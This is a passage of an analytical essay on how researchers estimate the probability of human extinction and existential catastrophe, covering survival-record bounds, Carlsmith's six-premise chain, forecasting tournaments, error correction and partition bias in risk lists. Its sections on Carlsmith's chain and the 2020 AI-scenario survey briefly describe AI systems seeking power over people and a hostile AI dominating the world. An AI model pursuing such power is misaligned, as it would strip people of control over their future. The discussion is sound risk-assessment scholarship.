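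A more serious worry is that only survivors can consult the record. If science takes a long time to develop, any species able to date its own fossils will find that it has lasted a long time, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. Suppose natural causes typically killed off a species like ours within 1,000 years, and science arrived by chance, after a million years on average. Nearly all such species would die out before developing science. The few that survived to develop it would have done so very early, so they would look back on about 1,000 years of survival, not 200,000. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. If science depends on a single chance step, the bias loosens the limits on that rate by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

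The reply fails if science takes a fixed time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, every species that asked the question would have survived at least that long, and those years would be no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. If extinctions came every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in 100 million, and anyone who accepts odds that low has little reason to rule out science starting early. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

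The usual mistake with this method is to apply the record to conditions that our ancestors never faced. Humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years without nuclear weapons is no evidence that nuclear weapons are safe. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. On those odds, if one such war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest limit in the table.

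*Extinction of the human species* reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the limits don't account for how old threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, an outbreak that would once have died out in one valley can now spread by plane. The limits are still useful, because anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern conditions made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural causes combined used to be, or 870 times if the lowest limit is right.

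Short records can also lead analysts to underestimate a risk. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in any year. A century would then have a 67 per cent chance of passing without an impact, and an analyst with only that century of data might conclude that the danger was negligible. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by Gordon Woo to count near misses as well. If several asteroids of that size had passed close to the Earth, the analyst would have good reason to raise the estimate.

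### Multiplying the steps towards a catastrophe

A catastrophe with no precedent may consist of steps that do have precedents, so researchers can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula for extinction, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, is a short example. Other researchers have estimated the chance that influenza research causes a global pandemic by multiplying the probability that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the probability that biosecurity then fails. Beard and colleagues report that two groups of experts used this same model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though the risk seems well suited to the method because laboratory infections can be counted. Breaking a risk into steps doesn't help much when people disagree about which past cases are relevant.

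The best-known chain of probabilities for artificial intelligence comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper is about AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

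| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
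| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put his figure at about 5 per cent in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10 per cent by 2022. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because anyone repeating the exercise today would have several more years of evidence, especially about the first two premises.

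The change from 5 to 10 per cent could reflect only modest changes of mind about the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it below 2 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether premise 3 deserves 30, 40 or 50 per cent, so the product of several such judgements can't be very precise.

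Some critics say that chains like this are biased as well as imprecise. They call the error the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. You can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each one a moderate probability. Suppose 80 per cent of a university's students graduate. Somebody who divides the degree into ten stages and gives each a generous-sounding 90 per cent will conclude that only 35 per cent graduate. To get the right answer, they would have to give each stage almost 98 per cent, and people hesitate to give numbers that high.

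People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the probability of a later one. A student who has passed nine stages is probably a good one and will probably pass the tenth. In Carlsmith's chain, premise 5 applies to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so an estimate of its probability has to take that damage into account. The damage might show that people's safeguards don't work, which would raise the probability, or it might frighten governments into acting, which would lower it.

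The chain also covers only one route to an AI catastrophe. It leaves out, for example, a dictator who rules through obedient AI, so multiplying the probabilities of its premises doesn't give the total probability of a catastrophe involving AI.

Defenders of the method can reply that multiplication is correct when each probability takes the earlier steps into account, and that the fault lies in the numbers people choose. A single overall guess is also risky, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, even though every added detail can only make the story less probable. Having to estimate each step counteracts this. Someone who accepts everything except premise 3, and would put it at 80 per cent, can also see that this disagreement doubles the final probability.

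The objection is still a good reason to check the result by dividing the argument another way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers closely related ground but lists a separate condition, that some AI systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are still in training. Adding this step at 80 per cent, without reconsidering the others, would cut Carlsmith's product by a fifth. Combining steps is another useful check. His figures for premises 3, 4 and 5 imply that if people have strong incentives to build these systems, there is about a 10 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses power to them. Somebody who agrees with all three figures but would have put the combined probability at 30 per cent has to revise at least one of these estimates.

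### Asking forecasters and specialists to argue it out

Forecasting tournaments collect estimates from many people, require them to explain their reasons and pay them for doing well. The largest on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, 169 people took part. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other relevant subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years away.

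Participants answered questions, discussed them in several stages and revised their forecasts. The institute couldn't reward correct predictions about 2100, because nobody will know the answers for decades, so it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. The organisers can check the latter straight away, but someone can predict other participants' forecasts well and still be wrong about 2100.

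The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) puts the median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster's at 9 per cent. The extinction figures were much lower and proportionally further apart.

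| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

Even the ranking of the dangers varies by source. Superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, while specialists considered pathogens the likelier cause. In Ord's table, engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His figures cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. A funder who used the superforecasters' list would therefore have different priorities from one who used Ord's.

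The named causes don't add up to the totals. The superforecasters' three medians sum to 0.46 per cent, less than half of their median for all causes. Part of the difference may come from natural disasters and other causes missing from the table. As with the 2008 survey, medians also don't have to add up, even when each person's answers do.

But that effect may be small here. The institute found that people who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pathogens and nuclear war. If the forecasters' order from least to most worried were the same for every danger, the same person would be the median each time, and the medians would add up as well as that person's own answers did. The closer the forecasters came to that pattern, the more of the gap must be due to unlisted causes or to people who never checked their sums. The expert column is harder to interpret because specialists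 in different subjects supplied its rows.

Beard and colleagues also warn that multiplying a group's median estimates for each step in a chain of events can misrepresent the group's view of the outcome. Suppose three people estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone. One answers 90 and 1 per cent, another 10 and 90, and the third 50 and 50. Multiplying each person's answers gives overall probabilities of 0.9, 9 and 25 per cent, with a median of 9. Multiplying the two median answers, 50 and 50, gives 25 per cent instead. A compiler who wants the group's view of the overall probability should therefore ask for it directly.

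*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of argument, despite financial rewards for persuasion. Some participants later complained about slow replies and hastily written notes. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed to figures showing that 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 6 per cent figure is therefore the view of specialists who were willing to spend months on the subject, and other specialists might have given a different one.

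By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute analysed the forecasts for these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised its findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups overestimated climate technology, expecting machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as they actually did.

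Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

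The institute found no significant link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so accuracy gives a compiler little basis for choosing whose extinction figures to trust. The surprises about AI are a good reason to distrust forecasts that relied on slow progress, but they don't show that the experts' 3 per cent was right, because someone could have predicted fast progress correctly and still been wrong about extinction. The next group of questions comes due in 2030.

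### Relying on one person's judgement

Many published estimates rest on personal judgement, without a forecasting tournament, a chain of probabilities or a historical record. Beard and colleagues found that 45 per cent of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that discussed AI. The Stern Review of 2006, on the economics of climate change, used a subjective estimate of the probability of human extinction to help decide how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. Ord's table and Bostrom's "25 per cent" also depend heavily on personal judgement, though both writers had studied the subject at length.

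Beard and colleagues describe a method for forming such an opinion, proposed by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, in which the judge writes down what each piece of evidence contributes. For example, people's ability to adapt to new environments might support a 30 per cent probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10 per cent probability of not surviving. The other 60 per cent stays unassigned because adaptability doesn't indicate which outcome it should go to. The judge then uses a formula to combine all the contributions. Others can see which pieces of evidence they would weigh differently. Beard and colleagues say that nobody had yet used this method well for existential risk.

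Most people who estimate these probabilities simply state a number. They tend to be overconfident, to notice evidence that supports what they already think, and to defend a figure once their name is attached to it. A few hours of training can teach most people to report their uncertainty fairly reliably, but few of those who published estimates mentioned having had any.

An interviewer can sometimes get useful answers from experts who at first dismiss a scenario. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, some denied that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. Most then gave useful and fairly similar answers. One still said it was impossible, but gave a reason that readers can argue with, which was that public health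 services would always manage to stop it.

Asking more people helps only if their opinions are independent. *Extinction of the human species* cites a recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad. It also notes that Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 19 per cent from the 2008 survey of conference participants, and that both are subjective. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Ord and many of the participants had probably been reading and discussing the same arguments. He worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran the 2008 survey.

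### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Some entries have extremely small probabilities, and these need a correction that the larger ones can usually do without. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the reader's own probability should be

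P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, here one in a billion. Suppose the report looks excellent, and the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe is still unlikely, say 1 in 1,000 again. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the probability now comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Recalculating its answer as one in ten billion would make no noticeable difference.

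A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and most flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. If the theory, model and calculations each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance that at least one isn't is about 0.3 per cent.

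Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, and a spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Careful papers on extinction contain errors too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the chance of surviving 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, assuming an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, but their formula gives about 1 in 485 million. This error is harmless because the correct figure makes their point slightly stronger, but other errors might not be.

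Allowing for mistakes raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any number that replaces it will be larger. A flaw in an estimate of 40 per cent could just as easily have made it too high as too low, and allowing for mistakes lowers extremely high estimates. An estimate of 10 per cent, with the same chances of error as in the example, stays at almost exactly 10 per cent.

A second argument can do a lot to show that something is safe, provided that it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments both support the figure of one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The overall probability of catastrophe then falls to about two in a billion.

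*Extinction of the human species* reports the astronomer Martin Rees's view that, according to the most favoured theories, physics experiments we can currently perform have no chance of destroying the Earth. If those theories might be wrong, the probability of disaster is still above zero. Cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies without causing a disaster, and this evidence is valuable because it depends less on having the right theory.

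The hardest number to choose is P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument fails, and a careless choice can make any remote danger look urgent. The survival record limits the choice for natural risks, but there is no such limit for a new technology. Ord gives exploding stars a 1 in a billion chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the astronomy behind this is wrong, the corrected figure for extinction by exploding stars would be at most about 1 in 9 million, because all natural extinction risks together probably come to less than 1 in 8,700 per century. That is more than a hundred times Ord's figure, but still far too small to change the list's total.

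The correction can also apply to personal judgement. Suppose a superforecaster's reasoning about engineered pathogens leads her to a probability of 1 in 10,000. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case she would put the probability at 5 per cent. Her overall probability should be about 6 in 10,000. If her original answer already allowed for her being wrong, she should not correct it again, because that would count the same doubt twice.

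### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on how well they use the available evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply them (accessibility), and how useful the results are for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
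| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
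| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal, and how well a method is applied can matter more than its rating. Using the survival record counts as extrapolation, which is rated low for rigour. That seems harsh here, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues claim only an upper limit and test it against several other kinds of evidence. The low rating fits better when someone extrapolates from small outbreaks or small wars to one that kills everyone.

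The methods rated most rigorous take the most work. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A Bayesian network is similar but also records how each event changes the probability of others, so it can represent a war that makes both a famine and a pandemic more likely. Its builder has to supply a probability for every connection, and when the evidence is thin, the result depends heavily on those choices. At the time of the review, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly. Climate models and astronomical surveys have stronger foundations, but a small team can't easily adapt them, and there is no comparable model of a dictatorship.

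Prediction markets let people bet on an outcome, so that those with better information can profit. A bet on human extinction could not pay out, because nobody would be left to collect. One proposal is to trade spots in survival shelters instead of money. Another is to bet on lesser events, such as whether a large asteroid will pass closer to the Earth than the Moon is, and use those bets to draw conclusions about the risk of extinction.

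Beard and colleagues thought researchers should make more use of structured discussion among experts. The tournament has since tried something similar on a large scale. It produced reasons that others can examine and a group forecast that was more accurate than most individual forecasts, but the two sides did not reach agreement. *Extinction of the human species*, published in 2025, still describes the probability of extinction from natural causes as extremely low and the probability from human causes as far more uncertain.

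A compiler will usually have to mix methods, since no single one covers both asteroids and AI. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely something is separately from its confidence in that judgement. Ord's entry for asteroids and comets might then read "1 in a million, from astronomical surveys, high confidence", and his entry for unaligned AI "1 in 10, one author's judgement in 2020, low confidence".

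## How the way the list is divided changes the probabilities

Ord's table has nine entries, but he could have divided the same dangers into five or fifteen. The total probability should be the same either way, but people's estimates tend to change with the division. If a list splits an entry in two, people tend to give the parts a higher combined probability than they would give the whole. If it leaves an entry out, they tend to give much of that entry's probability to the named entries that remain. This is called partition dependence, and it can affect a tournament, a survey or one person working alone, since all of them start from somebody's list of possibilities.

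### Why a car fails to start

In the classic experiment, reported in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students and experienced garage mechanics to judge why a car fails to start. They used fault trees with four to eight branches, including "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and a residual category, "all other problems".

One group of mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. They imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Causes from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so that entry should have grown by the number of cases the first group had given those three. It grew by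 only about half that number, and the rest of the cases went to the remaining branches. Students neglected the missing causes even more than the mechanics did.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding more causes beneath the existing branches had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Giving a cause its own heading therefore seems to raise its perceived importance more than listing it under another heading does.

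The two groups' answers can't both be right, but nobody compared them with records of real breakdowns, so we don't know which tree gave the more accurate figures. The mechanics' result is more worrying for people who compile lists of catastrophes, because the mechanics had seen plenty of cars that wouldn't start, while no expert on extinction has ever seen a case of it.

### Why people overlook what a list leaves out

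Mechanics know that ignitions fail, so ignorance can't explain why they neglected the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other explanations. The first is availability. People judge a cause to be likely when examples come to mind easily, and a heading brings examples to mind. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, someone might file a corroded cable under "battery", which would keep the estimate for "all other problems" low even though they hadn't forgotten the cable. The third is credibility. People may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and a low figure for "all other problems" would then be a sensible inference.

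To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's cover story, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity added to it whenever the designer couldn't make the causes or categories clear. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had definite expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

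This makes it doubtful that a warning that the list may be incomplete would help much, because it would make readers trust the list less without reminding them of anything missing. Availability bias is also worst for a true residual category, where nobody can think of any examples.

### Describing the same event in more detail

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general account in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

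In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B).

Suppose "a pandemic" has a support of 30 and "something else" has 70, so the judged probability of a pandemic is 30 per cent. Unpacking means replacing one broad entry with several narrower ones that cover the same events. Unpacking "a pandemic" into a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and a deliberate attack might give supports of 15, 15 and 10. These total 40, which raises the probability to 40 ÷ 110, or about 36 per cent. Unpacking "something else" instead might raise its support from 70 to 90, which lowers the probability of a pandemic to 30 ÷ 120, or 25 per cent. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that people's judgments shift in both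 of these ways.

They also found that when people compare only two possibilities, such as rain and no rain, the two probabilities add up to about 100 per cent. When people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, the total is usually higher. The excess is bigger when people give probabilities than when they estimate frequencies, such as how many cases in 100 have a certain cause. It also grows when people have evidence that fits several of the possibilities. For instance, a report of poor security at a laboratory might raise the estimates for both an accident and a theft.

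Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give higher estimates because they take the mention of a possibility, such as heart disease, as a hint that it is common. They asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could think that the researcher had chosen the number for a reason, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

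### The pull towards equal shares

Forgetting explains only part of the effect. Fox and Clemen (2005) argued in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start from an ignorance prior, a probability of 1/*n* for each of the *n* listed options, and then adjust it too little for what they know. They would start at 20 per cent for each danger on a list of five, and at 10 per cent for each on a list of ten. In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's answers were biased towards equal probabilities, both for separate events and for continuous quantities. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen concluded that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the researcher wants could not fully explain the results.

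The wording of a question can change how many options people have in mind, even without a written list. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked the same question in two ways. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across three questions of this kind, 49 per cent of those who got the many-option wording gave the equal-shares answer, such as 1/7, compared with 19 per cent of those who got the yes-or-no wording.

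Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the many-option wording simply makes people give lower numbers. They asked how likely it was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so giving each day an equal share yields 71 per cent, while a yes-or-no split yields 50 per cent. The average answer was 72 per cent with the many-option wording and 61 per cent with the yes-or-no wording. This time the many-option wording raised the answers, as the ignorance prior predicts.

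The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter that described a job applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but rather set in her ways. They knew the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate of her chance of being hired was 40 per cent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 per cent with the other wording.

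These experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. In 2024, Ding and Feldman repeated four of them in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, with 603 Americans recruited online, and published their plan before collecting the data. They judged the replication mostly successful. The questions about the hottest day, a lacrosse championship, the weekday and the job applicant all produced the effect, though it was weaker than in 2003.

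The questions about the stock market did not produce the effect consistently. One asked for the probability that IBM's share price would rise more than that of any other company in an index of 30. The other offered a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's share price rose the most. In the original experiment, which used General Motors, 23 per cent of people took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11 per cent took it with the other wording.

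A simple version of the theory doesn't easily explain this. An equal share among 30 companies (1/30) is further from one half than an equal share among seven teams (1/7), so the stock questions should have shown the largest effect. Perhaps people who have just read that the index contains 30 companies think of all 30 however the question is worded. But participants also read that the lacrosse league had seven teams, and the effect still appeared there.

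The bet was the only one of the four experiments in which people had to make a decision instead of giving a number. The evidence that dividing a list changes people's stated probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do. Ding and Feldman describe mixed results from related work on choices. In one experiment, people who could take sweets from three bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls, so the grouping affected what they took. One later study confirmed this, but another, with children as well as adults, found no such effect. A funder with nine headings might spread a budget across them in the same way, but these results aren't strong enough to assume it.

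### What the pull does to a list

A simple formula describes the pull:

*p* = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*s*.

Here *p* is the probability a person states for an entry, *n* is the number of entries, and *s* is the judged support, the probability the person would give if the number of entries had no influence. The entries' supports add up to 1. The weight *w* is how strongly the person is pulled toward giving every entry the same probability. If *w* is 0, they state *s*, and if *w* is 1, they state 1/*n* for every entry. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a model of this kind and presents experimental evidence for it.

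The 2003 results allow a rough estimate of *w*. For the job applicant, equal shares are 50 per cent under the yes-or-no wording and 10 per cent under the other, a difference of 40 points. The median answers differed by 17 points, so *w* was about 0.4. For the weekday question, equal shares differed by 21 points and the average answers by 11, so *w* was about 0.5. The replication found weaker effects, so 0.3 is a reasonable figure for an example.

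Suppose an analyst assumes that an existential catastrophe will occur and asks which kind it will be. The table shows what happens to the probabilities when *w* is 0.3 and someone divides "nuclear war" more and more finely without learning anything new about it. All the supports are invented.

| Entry | Judged support | Stated, with 5 entries | Stated, with nuclear war in 2 parts | Stated, with nuclear war in 6 parts |
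|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 40% | 34% | 33% | 31% |
| Pandemics | 30% | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| Nuclear war, all parts together | 10% | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| Asteroids and volcanoes | 5% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Everything else | 15% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 13.5% |

With five entries, each one gets 30 ÷ 5, or 6 points, from the pull. Nuclear war gets those 6 points plus 7 from its support (0.7 × 10), for a total of 13 per cent. If the compiler splits it into deliberate and accidental war, there are six entries, and each gets 5 points from the pull. Nuclear war now gets two of these shares, so its total rises to 17 per cent. If it is split into six parts, its total reaches 25 per cent and overtakes pandemics, although the analyst still thinks pandemics are three times as likely.

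Anyone who assigned probabilities to the entries on Bostrom's list of bangs might overestimate the risk from nanotechnology just because it has two entries and nuclear war has one.

The pull distorts entries with very small probabilities the most, and it can also change the total risk. Ord's nine entries and a tenth for "no existential catastrophe" make a list of ten. Suppose a reader's supports match Ord's figures and the reader has a weak pull of 0.1. The pull then contributes 1 percentage point to each entry. Naturally arising pandemics go from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent, a hundredfold increase, while unaligned AI stays at 10 per cent because that is already an equal share of the list. The total risk rises from 19 to 26 per cent. If the reader had instead answered a single yes-or-no question about existential catastrophe, the formula would have given 22 per cent.

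The same formula partly explains the fault-tree results. Suppose a tree has seven branches, and the three that will be removed have a combined support of 40 per cent, while "all other problems" has 8 per cent. With *w* at 0.3, people who see the full tree give those four branches a total of about 51 per cent. People who see the shorter, four-branch tree give "all other problems" about 41 per cent, even if they remember every missing cause. The entry therefore grows by about three quarters of the amount it should. The mechanics' entry grew by only half of that amount, so their *w* must have been higher than 0.3, or they must also have forgotten some causes.

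### Two errors in the entry for everything else

Forgetting always makes the residual category's probability too low. The pull towards equal shares can make it too low or too high, because it moves each entry from the level its support justifies towards 1/*n*. On a short list, 1/*n* is large, so this pull can raise the residual's probability while forgetting lowers it.

Suppose a list has six entries, so an equal share is 16.7 per cent. Suppose also that people forget half of what belongs in the residual category, and that their estimate for what is left then moves 30 per cent of the way towards the equal share.

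| Residual a careful analyst would give | After forgetting half | After the pull as well |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 4% | 2% | 6.4% |

People state less than half the correct figure when the residual should be 40 per cent, but too much when it should be 4 per cent, even though they have forgotten half of it. With these numbers, the errors cancel when the correct figure is about 8 per cent, but no compiler could know beforehand that it was.

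On a longer list of 30 entries, an equal share is only 3.3 per cent, so the pull towards equal shares adds just 1 point to the catch-all and does little to make up for what people have forgotten. Adding entries can therefore shrink the catch-all in two ways. Some of its contents may belong under the new entries, but the pull also adds less to it, and that second reduction has nothing to do with the evidence.

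### A survey that gave nearly equal answers

A survey of specialists in AI safety and governance produced averages that look suspiciously like an ignorance prior. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of several ways:

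- A single hostile AI system rapidly became powerful enough to dominate the world. The survey named this scenario after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Several AI systems that had learned to seek influence failed catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like".
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure, as in the first part of that post.
- Developments in AI led to or worsened a war between humans.
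- Somebody deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

An equal split among the six options would give each 16.7 per cent. On average, respondents gave each of the five named scenarios between 15 and 18 per cent, and "other scenarios" 25 per cent. The medians were lower, at 10 to 12.5 per cent for the named scenarios and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave the first three scenarios on the list a combined 50 per cent, the same as three equal shares would total.

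Clarke and colleagues emphasise how much the researchers disagreed, and don't consider a tendency to give every scenario the same probability. Their published averages are compatible with either explanation. The averages would be close to 1/6 if every respondent had a strong tendency to answer 1/6. But they would also be exactly 1/6 if nobody had this tendency and the respondents formed six groups of equal size, each certain of a different scenario.

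The individual answers help to separate these explanations. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Support can't be negative, so under the formula nobody can state less than *w*/*n*, and someone who states 5 per cent on a list of six must have a *w* of at most 0.3. The pull was therefore moderate at most for about three quarters of the researchers, and real disagreement must account for much of the evenness in the averages.

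The respondents' professional backgrounds may explain some of the disagreement. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which discusses the unpublished full paper, says that people working on policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers about failures to control what AI systems optimise for. The difference looked like roughly 10 versus 15 per cent on the graphs, and it would not be visible in an average over both groups.

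The argument from 1/6 also assumes that respondents divided 100 per cent among six options. Clarke and colleagues' *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* doesn't say whether the answers had to add up to 100. A newsletter summary in the comments on the LessWrong copy says that the survey asked people to "allocate probabilities across" the options, which suggests a fixed total. The published averages only weakly support this. If every respondent had answered all six questions and their answers had added up to 100, the six averages would also add up to 100. The published averages add up to between 100 and 115, so they fit a fixed total only if nearly all the named scenarios were at the bottom of their published range.

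A missing answer could explain the difference, because the averages may come from different sets of people. Clarke wrote in the comments that the survey asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The scenarios also partly overlapped, despite notes such as the one that excluded AI-related wars from "misuse". If respondents treated each scenario as a separate yes-or-no question, their answers would have been pulled towards a half instead of a sixth. An answer of 5 per cent would then imply a *w* of at most 0.1, and disagreement would have to explain even more.

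The figure of 25 per cent for "other scenarios" is above an equal share, so these specialists did not neglect the catch-all as the students did with the car. But some of them described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. The entry therefore partly covered scenarios that specialists had already identified, and only partly covered unidentified ones, so a reader can't use the 25 per cent as an estimate of how much of the danger from AI was unknown in 2020.

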